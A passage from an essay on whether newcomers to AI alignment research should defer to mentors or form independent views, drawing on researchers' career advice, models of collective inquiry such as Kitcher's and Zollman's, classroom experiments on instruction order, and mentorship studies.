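A newcomer who starts with a survey studies several agendas and the objections to each before committing to one. Many do this through a course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of readings and group discussions whose curriculum Ngo designed.

There is a good argument for examining the assumptions behind research agendas early. Feedback on the large questions is so weak that an alignment researcher can work productively within an agenda for years without learning whether its assumptions are sound. To find out how plausible they are, she has to examine them directly and compare them with those of other agendas. This is easier before she has a job, colleagues and publications that depend on one agenda.

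In career advice published in 2023, however, Ngo thought that most people who had already chosen alignment research, but had no background in machine learning research, should put practical skill before the survey. He still recommended that all alignment researchers eventually learn the ideas in the curriculum. He wrote that people from physics and mathematics tend to overestimate how much theory they need, and that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start.

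His other reason is that mentors are scarce. He thinks the main priority for someone with little research experience should be finding the best mentor they can. Most of the best researchers were not working on alignment, so a mentor outside the field might be better, provided they would be glad to supervise work relevant to alignment.

If he is right, the order depends partly on what a newcomer is offered. MATS made offers to about one in 17 applicants for summer 2026. An applicant who turned down a place to finish comparing agendas might not get another, and she could do much of the reading later. Someone without an offer loses little by doing the survey while she waits. Mentors may also be easier to find than the MATS offer rate suggests, because people tend to approach the same few. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that junior researchers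 can often mentor newcomers well, and that someone who had joined his team in the previous six months was much more likely to have time than he was. He suggests writing to a paper's first author instead of the eminent academic listed last.

Newcomers can also borrow someone else's survey, such as the one in Ngo's advice. He thought the most promising areas were interpretability, alignment theory, and *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge the work of very capable models. He also named several lines of research that he thought newcomers overrated. A newcomer who adopts his ranking saves months, but she is deferring to Ngo, and if a researcher from one of the lines he considered overrated challenges her, she will have to read the critiques he linked to.

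Nanda also compared agendas, by working on them. After his degree he took a year out and did three internships in a row, on theoretical safety work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and on interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and tried to ask every researcher he met how their work would matter. Then he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, still unsure that it was the best choice. Nanda now tells newcomers to get into research within a month, but he sampled several kinds of research before he settled on one. His year gave him both practice and a comparison, but few newcomers will get three internships.

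### Advice from people who succeeded

Survivorship bias affects everything in the three accounts above. People ask Nanda, Shah and Ngo for advice because all three became established researchers. People who spent months thinking alone, reached no conclusion and took a job elsewhere seldom publish advice on how to enter the field. Suppose 100 people start with projects and 30 succeed, while another 100 start with the problem and 10 succeed. A newcomer would find successful people recommending both orders, and couldn't tell from their advice that one worked three times as often.

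Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck. He entered interpretability when it was exciting but tiny, and in a fast-growing field people can very quickly become some of the most experienced, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Hundreds of people now work on interpretability, so someone who follows the same steps in 2026 won't get the same advantage. Nanda's advice also draws on his mentoring. By the time of the interview he had mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were doing important work at leading AI companies. But most of them came through a selective programme, and he had no similar group who had started another way to compare them with. Classroom experiments allow that comparison, though with easier material.

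His early difficulties are also evidence. When he was told to form his own view, he thought he alone had to establish, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research direction was best. He became anxious and avoided the subject. It helped to realise that he could try the field for a year and still go into finance afterwards, and to hear from a researcher at OpenAI who said his own views had been unclear at first and had come with time.

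Shah often encourages people to build their own views, so he asked Nanda how many of those who try run into problems like this. Nanda guessed "maybe 40%". He based this on his own experience and what readers had told him about theirs, which he noted was far from a random sample, so the figure is very rough. But even if the real share is 15%, anyone who gives this advice to 20 newcomers should expect about three of them to be worse off in the way Nanda was, at least for a time.

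### Reading without reaching a view

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes trying and failing to form a view. She was a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree and about five years' experience in machine learning, and in her free time she organised events for the Finnish branch of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. Many people in the movement considered AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and she wanted to know whether they were right, rather than to choose a research agenda.

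For several years she avoided the question by telling herself that she didn't know enough, or wasn't talented enough to help anyway. In 2021 she decided to read until she either agreed or knew why she didn't. She took the danger less seriously after finishing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than people. One proposal in it involved approximating the values of AIs built by aliens in other universes, which made it hard for her to trust the more sensible parts. *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, seemed much more credible to her, but still very far from any method she knew. When she disagreed with friends, they sent her links, which seldom answered her objection.

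She then took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. She got better at talking about the subject, but noticed that after each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had found her out. In discussions she had been playing a confident character who knew the jargon and talked about safety as something "we" should work on. Any new argument changed the character's opinions but not her own. This is close to *shallow deference*, adopting an agenda's conclusions and vocabulary without the reasons behind them, except that she realized she was doing it.

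She also realised that she was afraid of both answers. If the risk was real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided to stop thinking about AI risk. They said yes, and she concluded that the pressure to have a coherent opinion came mostly from herself.

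She had learned to answer a bad argument for dismissing the risk. Her university's popular online course suggested that a superintelligent system told to make paper clips would be intelligent enough to know that people don't want the whole Earth turned into a factory. Earlier she would have thought this made sense, but now she could explain that a system can understand what people want without being built to pursue it. She still couldn't say how large the risk was or understand why her friends were so sure of it.

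Her case doesn't neatly fit any of the three orders. She had plenty of practical skill in machine learning, but it hadn't grown into a view about AI risk. This fits Shah's claim that people come to understand the thing they work on. But she had also read about and discussed the larger question, as he recommends, and that wasn't enough either. Unlike Shah, she had hardly any contact with people who worked on AI safety, and she did all this alongside a job. It is hard to tell from one case which of these mattered most.

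When Hyvärinen asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought the subject was important and had started reading for that reason. Three people on the course who had worked in machine learning all named *Superintelligence*, which had put her off. So if a convinced researcher says that a few months of reading gave them a clear view, they may have been partly convinced before they started. Ngo replied to Hyvärinen that she was probably unconvinced in large part because she held the arguments to an unusually high standard. He also rewrote a passage of the curriculum that she had criticised for describing an AI as deceiving people when they had misjudged its behaviour.

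### When AI agents do the junior work

Most of this advice dates from a time when a beginner spent much of her week writing code and running experiments. AI systems now do a good deal of that work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is also about its research in general, and alignment results are often harder to check than most.

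Even with these limits, the definition roughly covers Ines's first project. Her mentor could describe the probe he wants in a paragraph and have an agent train it. People have drawn two conclusions about what she should do instead, and they differ on what should come first.

A new researcher now needs judgment sooner. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, so the main bottleneck in alignment research has become turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. AI can help brainstorm precise versions of a question, but it can't yet replace the person who judges whether one of them captures the original worry. Africa wrote in March 2026 that this was unlikely to change within 18 months. He expects senior researchers with good taste to become much more valuable, and thinks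 the field should stop funding people for their capacity to implement things. If he is right, newcomers can no longer count on being useful for a year or two by carrying out a mentor's ideas, which was the main attraction of starting with skill and deferring on the rest.

But it doesn't follow that newcomers can acquire judgment by starting with the larger questions. Africa explains which ability is scarce, but people may still get it only by doing research. Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, describes the same difficulty in software engineering. He attributes almost all of his taste to thousands of repetitions of routine coding and bug fixing, and very little to talent. Agents will now do that work, so he tells junior engineers that they have to seek out taste and judgment deliberately. The comparison with alignment is loose, because a programmer usually finds out when her program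 fails. Alignment researchers get fewer clear signals, so if anything his worry is more serious for them, because they have a greater need for the signals that come from handling the details themselves.

In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models were good at junior-level work and bad at expert work, which made it much easier for beginners to enter a field. He says beginners should write code themselves when the point is to learn from it, using the model only as a tutor, but can let the model write it when they just need the result. He also prefers having a model set questions about a paper to having it summarise the paper, because people who read a summary can't easily tell whether they have understood. In his guide, he credits better models with a good part of a striking improvement in the people he mentored within about half a year. That improvement was in what they produced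 during a few months of mentoring, and it will take longer to see whether they also learned to choose good problems.

A rough calculation shows how agents could help or hurt someone who starts with projects. Suppose Ines has twelve weeks, and each project takes her one week of choosing the question and interpreting the results, plus three weeks of coding and running experiments. She can finish three projects. If agents cut the three weeks to half a week, she can finish eight, and so has more chances to find out whether a question was worth asking. But she still sees her mentor for an hour a week, so he can give each project an hour and a half instead of four. Agents therefore make the existing shortage of mentor time worse, unless Ines can catch more of her mistakes without him.

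Doing some of the work by hand matters here. In a morning, an agent might give Ines a probe that classifies 96% of the test statements correctly, and it might even balance the statements' lengths without being asked. But she noticed the geography problem because she had been working with her data for weeks, and if the agent had also written the statements, she might never have read them. She could build the first dataset herself, then let an agent build the next one and check it for the faults she now knows about.

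So the two conclusions are compatible. If judgment matters earlier and people get it mainly by doing research, newcomers should still start with projects but make more of the decisions in them from the beginning. They have less reason to spend a year following instructions whose purpose they don't understand. It is less clear how long human judgment will stay scarce. Africa's forecast runs only to September 2027, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ines would probably need longer than that to develop a senior researcher's taste, so she can't use either date to predict how valuable it will be once she has it.

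## Models of individual accuracy and collective diversity

A newcomer who defers usually ends up with more accurate beliefs than one who doesn't, but a field in which everybody defers can learn less than one in which some people form their own views. Philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this conflict. The models leave out most of what happens in a real research community, but they show which assumptions lead to which advice.

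### Pooling estimates

Suppose ten experienced researchers each estimate how many years it will take before AI models can hide their lies from probes like Ines's. Each researcher's error has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so a typical estimate is off by about a year. They have read the same papers, so when one of them guesses too high the others probably do too, and the correlation between any two researchers' errors is 0.5.

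When n judges each have error variance s² and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average of their estimates has error variance s²(r + (1 − r)/n). For ten researchers with s = 1 year and r = 0.5, that is 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 0.55, so the average is typically off by about nine months. If their errors were independent, the variance would be 0.1. With a correlation of 0.5, it can't fall below 0.5 however many researchers join, because averaging cancels only the errors they don't share.

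Ines has thought about the question for a few months. Her errors have a variance of 4, so she is typically off by two years. If she has to bet on the answer, she should drop her own figure and use the experts' average, which cuts the variance of her error from 4 to 0.55.

Ines can still improve the field's estimate if her errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. The best way to combine the two is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The experts' average has a precision of 1.82 and Ines's estimate has 0.25, so hers gets about 12% of the weight, and the pooled variance is 1/2.07, or 0.48. This reduces the typical error by only about two weeks. But an eleventh expert like the other ten would have reduced the variance only to 0.545, and no number of such experts could have brought it below 0.5. Although Ines is much less accurate than any of the experts,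 adding her estimate reduces the variance about fifteen times as much as adding another expert would.

If she reports the experts' average as her own view, the variance stays at 0.55, and people who don't know where she got her figure may be misled, as Charlie was when he counted three believers.

Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, since Ines learned much of what she knows from these researchers. Let V be the variance of their average, and c the covariance between its error and hers. In this example, c is twice the correlation between her error and each expert's. The best weight for her estimate is (V − c)/(V + 4 − 2c), and the pooled variance is (4V − c²)/(V + 4 − 2c).

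| Correlation between Ines's errors and each expert's | Best weight for her estimate | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.54 |
| 0.275 | 0% | 0.55 |

So her estimate adds nothing at a correlation of 0.275, even though she is still much less correlated with the experts than they are with one another. Above that, the best weight is negative, because her errors are mostly an exaggerated version of theirs. Nobody would know the correlation well enough to use a negative weight. The more likely mistake is to treat her as independent when she isn't. If her correlation with each expert is 0.5 and her estimate still gets a 12% weight, the variance rises to 0.70, which is worse than leaving her out.

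Correlated errors also limit how much a group of newcomers can improve the pool. Ten newcomers with independent errors would bring the pool's error down to 0.23. If their errors are uncorrelated with the experts' but correlate with one another at 0.5, because newcomers tend to have the same first ideas, the ten would bring it down only to 0.44.

People also hear one another's estimates before giving their own. A commenter on Lewis's essay on epistemic modesty described unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. People announce their guesses in turn, and each guess is a mixture of what the person observed and the average of the guesses so far. The more weight everyone gives to the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. The effect can be calculated for a crowd of a hundred whose observations have variance 1. If each person after the first gives the crowd's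 average 90% of the weight, the final average has a variance of about 0.43, which is no better than the average of two or three independent observers. The last person's guess is still much more accurate than her own observation, with a variance of about 0.36 instead of 1. If each person gives the average 50% of the weight, the final average is about as accurate as that of 42 independent observers.

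These calculations assume the variances are known, but alignment researchers get too little feedback on the large questions to estimate theirs. If Ines's variance is 40 rather than 4, she should get less than 2% of the weight even when she is fully independent.

### Dividing the work

People can average their estimates, but Ines has to spend most of her working week on one agenda. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a community of scientists should divide itself among rival approaches. He imagined an experiment in 1787 that shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of the old chemistry, which explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, to 51–49 in favour of Lavoisier's. If every chemist had followed the evidence, the whole profession would have changed sides at once. A "philosopher-monarch" who could assign chemists to theories would never have allowed this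 when the evidence was so close.

Kitcher's example is a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models out of something like toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so all of them use X-rays, and in Kitcher's example they still haven't found the structure.

In one version of the model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 50% for X-rays (p₁) and 30% for model-building (p₂). These figures are invented, as Kitcher works with symbols. If all 20 use X-rays, the community has a 49% chance of success. The best number to assign to X-rays is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, or about 11, where N is the size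 of the community. With 11 people on X-rays and nine on models, the chance rises to about 70%. Splitting the group helps when there are many workers, when methods respond quickly to effort, or when the two prospects are close.

Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist in the crowded X-ray group now has a reason to switch, because she would have fewer rivals for the prize if the other method succeeded. With the same figures, chemists stop switching when 14 use X-rays and six use the other method, which gives the community a 68% chance of success. So selfish chemists do nearly as well as the monarch could, and much better than chemists who each choose the method most likely to be right.

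In another version of the model, a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields much, and the prize is less effective at drawing people to a second method. Suppose a method reaches its full chance of success with six people and has very little chance with one. When all 20 chemists work on X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. Someone who left alone to build models would have about 2.2%, so nobody leaves. But if a laboratory director leaves and takes two students along, the three have a combined 15% chance, or 5% each. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible.

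This bears on apprenticeship because the students in the example are deferring. They change method because their director did, and the community gains from it. A field can therefore maintain several agendas even if every newcomer defers, as long as they defer to different people. Nanda's crude rule of taking the majority view of five leading researchers would put all newcomers on one agenda, while his alternative of picking one of the five at random would spread them out. Simulations in *Better than Best* show that a group whose members each copy a randomly chosen solution better than their own can outperform a group whose members always copy the best one. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated mixtures of "followers" and "mavericks" and found that mavericks stimulate followers to produce more. They thought a mixed population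 ideal in many areas of research.

Kitcher's result depends on large simplifications, which he admits. He assumes that everybody knows and agrees on each method's chances, that only one method can succeed, and that people can recognise a correct answer when they get one. The last assumption causes the most trouble in alignment. Prize-seekers spread out because the prize goes to whoever turns out to be right. If nobody can yet tell who is right, the rewards go to work that senior people currently find promising, and ambition pulls newcomers towards the crowd.

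### Sharing results

A researcher may also abandon a good idea because of what she hears. Zollman (2025) defines network epistemology as the study of how a social network's structure affects the way people acquire, pass on and give up beliefs. In his well-known 2007 model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that the old one works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with random opinions. In each round, a scientist gives 1,000 patients the treatment she thinks is better, then uses Bayes's rule to update her opinion on her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.

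Scientists who use the old treatment learn nothing about the new one, so if everybody comes to favour the old treatment, research on the new one stops and the mistake is permanent. In the simulations, groups in which everyone sees everyone's results agree sooner than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, but they agree on the worse treatment more often. An unlucky run of results reaches the whole connected group at once, whereas in a ring a few people who haven't heard of it carry on testing. The group needs *transient diversity*, meaning that several options stay in use long enough to get a fair test before the group settles on one. In later simulations, Zollman got the same benefit by giving the scientists initial opinions that were hard to shift.

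Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting contact between researchers helped only when inquiry was hard because there were few researchers, little data per round and hardly any difference between the options. Otherwise it slowed them down, so the model doesn't support a general rule that newcomers should avoid reading one another's work. They reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared from 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. Among 100 scientists, the ring found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

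Alignment looks much like the hard case, because few people work on any one agenda and their results seldom separate good agendas from bad ones. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring data. Researchers can keep testing an option that seems worse, out of stubbornness or to explore, or they can require more evidence before dropping one. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the treatment they think is inferior. Rings do better when this is rare, and fully connected groups do better when it is common. In *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), simulated scientists who discounted evidence from their neighbours took longer to reach the truth.

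So if Ines wants to be useful to the field, the models support reading everyone's results and continuing for a while to work on something other people have given up. Zollman's scientists share data rather than opinions, so none of them defers in the relevant sense. Each of them also sees within one round how well a treatment worked. That fits a question such as which kind of probe catches more false statements, where Ines and her colleagues can compare results every week, but not the choice between interpretability and AI control. Nobody has yet collected any results from the systems that choice is about. Rosenstock and colleagues are unsure which real communities resemble the model, and use it to find effects that might occur.

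### Rules that fail alone and work together

The independence thesis holds that rules that make an individual reliable need not make a group reliable, and vice versa. *The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, proves this mathematically for scientists who repeatedly choose among several actions, such as testing one theory or another, and see their own and their neighbours' results. A method is a rule that turns what a scientist has seen so far into probabilities for the next choice. A method succeeds in isolation if the probability that a scientist working alone chooses the best action approaches one in the long run. A set of methods succeeds as a group if the same is true of every scientist in a network that uses them.

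One rule that works for a scientist working alone is to test the theory with the best results so far, but in round n to test a random theory instead with probability about 1/n. The random tests become rarer but never stop, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a good theory that did badly in early tests will always be tested again.

Now suppose she explores less when she has more evidence from other people. With two neighbours she sees three times as many experiments as she performs, so she cuts the probability of a random test to 1/n³. Because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to only about 1.2, she can expect to make about one random test in her whole career. Her neighbours do the same. The group may therefore settle permanently on a worse theory, even though each of them would have found the best one alone.

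The reverse case is a group of enthusiasts. Each has a favourite theory, tests it with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests whatever has done best so far. Alone, an enthusiast can get stuck, since she only ever tries her favourite and the current leader. But if every theory has at least one enthusiast and all of them are connected, the best theory keeps getting tested. The neighbours of its enthusiasts notice the results, then their neighbours do, until everyone has adopted it. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think much of cognitive psychology works like this.

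Part of the thesis fails under a stricter standard, on which a method is good only if it finds the best action whatever methods the people around the scientist use. If every scientist in a group uses such a method, the group succeeds. But a group can also meet the standard when none of its members do.

These proofs cover what happens after unlimited time, not how long a group takes. Anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years will care more about speed. The proofs also assume a fixed network in which results are visible and keep the same odds. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the thesis in principle but doubt most real examples of rational groups with irrational members. In an information cascade, someone who acts on her own evidence looks irrational, since copying the others would make her more accurate. Rich and Liu see her as cooperating,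 because she gives up some accuracy so that others can learn from her. On that account, Ines needn't be stubborn or overconfident to help the field, but she does need to give up some accuracy knowingly and willingly for other people's benefit.

### Modesty and expert autonomy

Philosophers who disagree about deference divide along the same line. Lewis extends the argument about Adam and Beatrice to virtually every belief, and recommends following an idealised consensus of experts. The pooled estimate is the numerical version of that consensus. As advice to one person about what to believe, Lewis's recommendation is hard to fault, provided that she has picked the right experts.

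According to an old Enlightenment ideal, people should not take things on others' say-so when they can weigh the evidence themselves. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén rejects this as advice for everyone but accepts it for those who serve as experts. He argues that, other things being equal, autonomy among experts makes their joint testimony more reliable, which benefits both laypeople and experts in other fields. He later called his position "qualified" because autonomy is valuable only in someone whom others might consult on the question, and "altruistic" because it mainly benefits those others.

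The pooled formula shows how much depends on "other things being equal". Suppose the ten researchers stop deferring to one another. Their errors become less correlated, but each loses the benefit of the others' judgment, so each one's variance rises from 1 to 1.5. If the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the pooled variance drops from 0.55 to 0.42 and Dellsén is right. If it falls only to 0.4, the pooled variance rises to 0.69. The break-even correlation is about 0.3, and no theorem can establish which side of it a real field is on. Wright (2024), in *Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that Dellsén's result is mistaken and that no purely formal proof could establish the value of autonomy. He thinks that value comes from experts approaching a question from different viewpoints and criticising one another. He looks at the expert committees that Norway and Sweden appoint to advise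 on legislation, where members can come under pressure to agree for the sake of consensus.

Dellsén's condition applies to only some of the decisions Ines has to make. Nobody will consult her this year on whether AI systems might escape human control, so she can follow Lewis on that question without harming anyone. But other people will rely on her about her own dataset. If her paper reports that the probe works, readers will assume that is her own judgment, not a repetition of her mentor's confidence. After a few months in the field, she is already an expert on that dataset in Dellsén's sense.

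### Betting on one view and reporting another

Lewis suggests a way to have both individual accuracy and collective diversity. He thinks it is usually more helpful for a person to make her own view public than her all-things-considered view, because others can then pool it with theirs. The all-things-considered view is mostly for private use. Applied to research, this means Ines bets on the pooled view, reports her own, and spends some of her time finding out whether her own is right. This has no downside in the pooling example, where she tells people her own figure, they give it 12% of the weight, and she bets on the result like everybody else.

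Kitcher considered a case where scientists believe the better-supported theory but some of them work on the other one. He objected that a scientist who only wants true beliefs has no reason to do this, since working on a theory that is probably false is likely to lead her to more falsehoods. Working on the less-supported theory makes sense only if she cares what the community ends up knowing and takes into account what everyone else is doing.

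If Ines wants to raise the community's chance of success, she can defer to the experts on every fact and still join the minority. Suppose 16 of Kitcher's chemists use X-rays and four build models, with the same prospects as before. Ines accepts the experts' figures, including their view that X-rays are the better method. One more person on X-rays raises the community's chance by about 0.4 percentage points, while one more on models raises it by about 2.4, so she would help more by building models. Much of the apparent conflict between deferring and diversity comes from asking the experts which method is best when the newcomer's decision depends on where she would help most.

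Funding and careers put more strain on the compromise. Suppose Ines expects a funder to favor applicants whose views resemble those of senior researchers, so she reports a figure three quarters of the way from her own to theirs. Anyone who gives that report the usual 12% weight gets a pooled variance of 0.52 instead of 0.48, so more than half of her contribution is lost. They could correct for this if they knew how far she had moved her figure, but she is unlikely to tell them. A funder who rewards originality could lead her to exaggerate her disagreement instead. If she doubles the distance between her figure and the experts', the variance returns to 0.55, the same as without her report. If she triples it, the variance is 0.75, worse than if she had reported nothing.

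Ines faces the same pressure when she chooses what to work on, and the stakes are higher. Suppose reviewers who believe in X-rays fund 60% of the newcomers who propose X-ray work and 20% of those who propose models. Ines still does more expected good by applying to build models, since 20% of 2.4 points is about twice 60% of 0.4. But doing so raises her chance of being turned down, and so of having no income next year, from 40% to 80%. Under the compromise, she would take that risk for the field, and people who need a salary or a visa often cannot. The compromise works where somebody else carries the risk, for example a programme that sets aside places for several agendas, or a laboratory director who has already secured the money for an unpopular one.

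Independence is easier to protect in the opinions newcomers report than in their careers, because a wrong opinion needn't harm anyone. Ines's mentor can ask for her estimate before giving his own, and ask separately what she would bet on. If he then argues with her reasons without tying her place in the group to her answer, she has little to gain by moving her estimate towards his.

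## Evidence from classrooms and scientific careers

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some newcomers to follow a mentor and others to work things out for themselves, then compared what they had achieved some years later. That experiment would provide the most direct evidence for Ines's choice. The nearest evidence comes from education studies of whether students learn more by attempting a problem before or after a teacher explains it, and from records of thousands of scientific careers.

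### Whether to try before being taught

In 2006 Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that teaching with little guidance fails novices because it ignores the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) explain the theory behind this in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*. People can work with about four new items at once, or fewer, but they can draw on long-term memory without any known limit. A pupil can learn the names of forest animals one at a time. To work out what happens to the hawks when the slugs decline, she has to keep in mind both that thrushes eat slugs and that hawks eat thrushes. Once she knows the food chain well, she no longer has to keep each link in mind separately. The number of items a learner must handle together is called *element interactivity*, and it falls as she gains expertise.

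In her second week, Ines has to think about how her probe learns, what the labels mean, which statements she held out for testing and how the true statements differ from the false ones, while her mentor sees one familiar problem in the same results.

In remarks published by the World Economic Forum (2021), Manu Kapur, a professor at ETH Zurich, recommends puzzling over a relevant problem before exploring the principles behind it. In his method, *productive failure*, learners attempt a problem without help, and then the teacher explains the standard method and builds on what they tried. The problem has to make sense without technical terms, draw on things the learners already know, and allow several approaches. Kapur suggests that learners discover gaps in their knowledge during the attempt, and that they notice more in the correct solution because they can compare it with their own. He may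 also be right that they are more motivated.

Both sides think beginners should get a full explanation, but they disagree about when. Neither supports leaving them to form a view with no teaching.

Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 53 studies containing 166 comparisons between solving problems before instruction and receiving instruction first. They found a moderate, statistically significant advantage for solving problems first. They wrote in Times Higher Education that they focused particularly on secondary school pupils and undergraduates learning mathematics, the sciences and medicine.

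Ashman and colleagues object that only some of these studies isolate the effect of the order of instruction and problem solving. In one, different teachers taught the two groups. In a 2014 study, Kapur had students who had already learned the method spend a long time solving one problem in several ways, which few teachers would ask them to do. Ashman and colleagues accept that more recent studies mostly avoid such faults.

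A real course at Kapur's own university provides weaker evidence. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports that students could try extra problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. Normally 55% of students pass the course, and the pass rate among those who did the problems was 20 percent higher. But they had volunteered for the extra work, and such students would probably have passed more often anyway.

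### Ten-year-olds and light bulbs

Ashman and colleagues ran two randomised experiments that varied only whether students tried problems before or after a lecture. The first involved 64 children aged about ten, at an independent school in Victoria, Australia, who had not studied energy efficiency before. The researchers assigned 30 to try problems first and 34 to hear the lecture first, and seated the groups in alternate rows of one lecture theatre.

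Each problem listed the electrical energy that several light bulbs used per second and the light energy they gave out, and the children had to find the most or least "energy saving" bulb. In one example, bulb A used 30 joules and gave out 15 as light, B used 20 and gave out 12, and C used 30 and gave out 12. Dividing light by electricity gives 50%, 60% and 40%, so B saves the most energy. Many children choose A because it gives out the most light. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in a problem like this, at least twice what working memory is thought to hold.

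For 15 minutes, the problems-first group worked through a booklet of six problems without instruction, while the others read about unrelated subjects such as deep-sea organisms. Then everyone had the same 25-minute lecture, in which the teacher demonstrated the method and explained why the common mistake was wrong. The groups swapped tasks for the last 15 minutes. Six days later, all the children took two tests, one of similar problems and one of transfer problems, which changed the setting, such as to electric fans, or added a step.

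In the second experiment, the researchers gave 71 other children harder problems, which listed the heat from each bulb instead of the light. The children had to subtract before they could divide, which raised the number of elements to 12. They took the tests the next day.

| Average score | Lecture first | Problems first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, similar problems (out of 35) | 24.7 | 17.6 |
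| Experiment 1, transfer problems (out of 28) | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Experiment 2, similar problems (out of 48) | 31.1 | 21.4 |
| Experiment 2, transfer problems (out of 27) | 15.2 | 10.2 |

The lecture-first group scored about half a standard deviation higher on all four tests. The difference was statistically significant on three of them and just missed the usual threshold on the first set of transfer problems (p = 0.06). Because assignment to the groups was random, the order very probably caused the difference, at least for these children and this lesson.

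It is less clear that the experiments refute Kapur. Both groups heard the lecture together, so the teacher couldn't build on the children's attempts and could only correct a mistake that earlier pupils had made. The children were also younger than most of the students Sinha and Kapur had in mind. And Ashman and colleagues did not test simple material, for which trying first may work better according to their theory.

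Ashman and colleagues think complexity explains why the two literatures disagree. They cite two studies by another group. The first, in 2015, found that students learned more from a lecture if they had studied worked examples beforehand than if they had explored the problem themselves. The second, in 2017, gave students more practice and found the opposite, perhaps because the practice had made the material less taxing. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first approaches* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2020) also proposes complexity as one of several possible reasons for the disagreement. *Instructional sequences in science teaching* (Zhang and Sweller, 2024) likewise suggests that teachers should use investigations differently depending on how complex the subject is and how much the students know. A weakness of this explanation is that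 complexity depends on what the learner already knows, so it is easy to decide after the fact that the material must have been simple.

If it is right anyway, Ines's mentor should explain how probes go wrong before she trains her first one. By her third dataset, she should look for the faults herself and write down what she finds before he tells her what he sees. Either way, she should not wait long for an explanation. The children struggled for a quarter of an hour, whereas Shah spent months alone in his room and nobody explained the standard solution to him at the end.

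Most of the larger questions in alignment have no standard solution. The teacher in Victoria knew which bulb was best, and the researchers could mark the tests without any judgment. Ines's mentor is in the same position when he looks at her dataset, and nearly so if she is repeating a published experiment, but nobody is when she chooses between interpretability and AI control. Classroom experiments are therefore some guide to how she should learn techniques, but they are very little help in deciding whether to defer on which research agenda to pursue.

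### Protégés who leave their mentor's topics

Scientific careers last long enough to show what happens after an apprenticeship. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés who published more than 1.1 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They identified most mentor–protégé pairs from doctoral theses.

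Talented students tend to choose distinguished mentors, so these students might do well even if their mentors taught them nothing. To account for this, the researchers grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including discipline, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The match covered only the years before the prize, so a student couldn't have known which mentor would win it.

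The students of future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize themselves as the students of matched mentors, after statistical adjustment. They were also 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. The two sets of students got almost identical first jobs, which suggests that they started out equally promising. But the evidence is observational, and a mentor who is about to do prizewinning work may attract students who can recognise a good problem, an ability that publication records and first jobs would not show.

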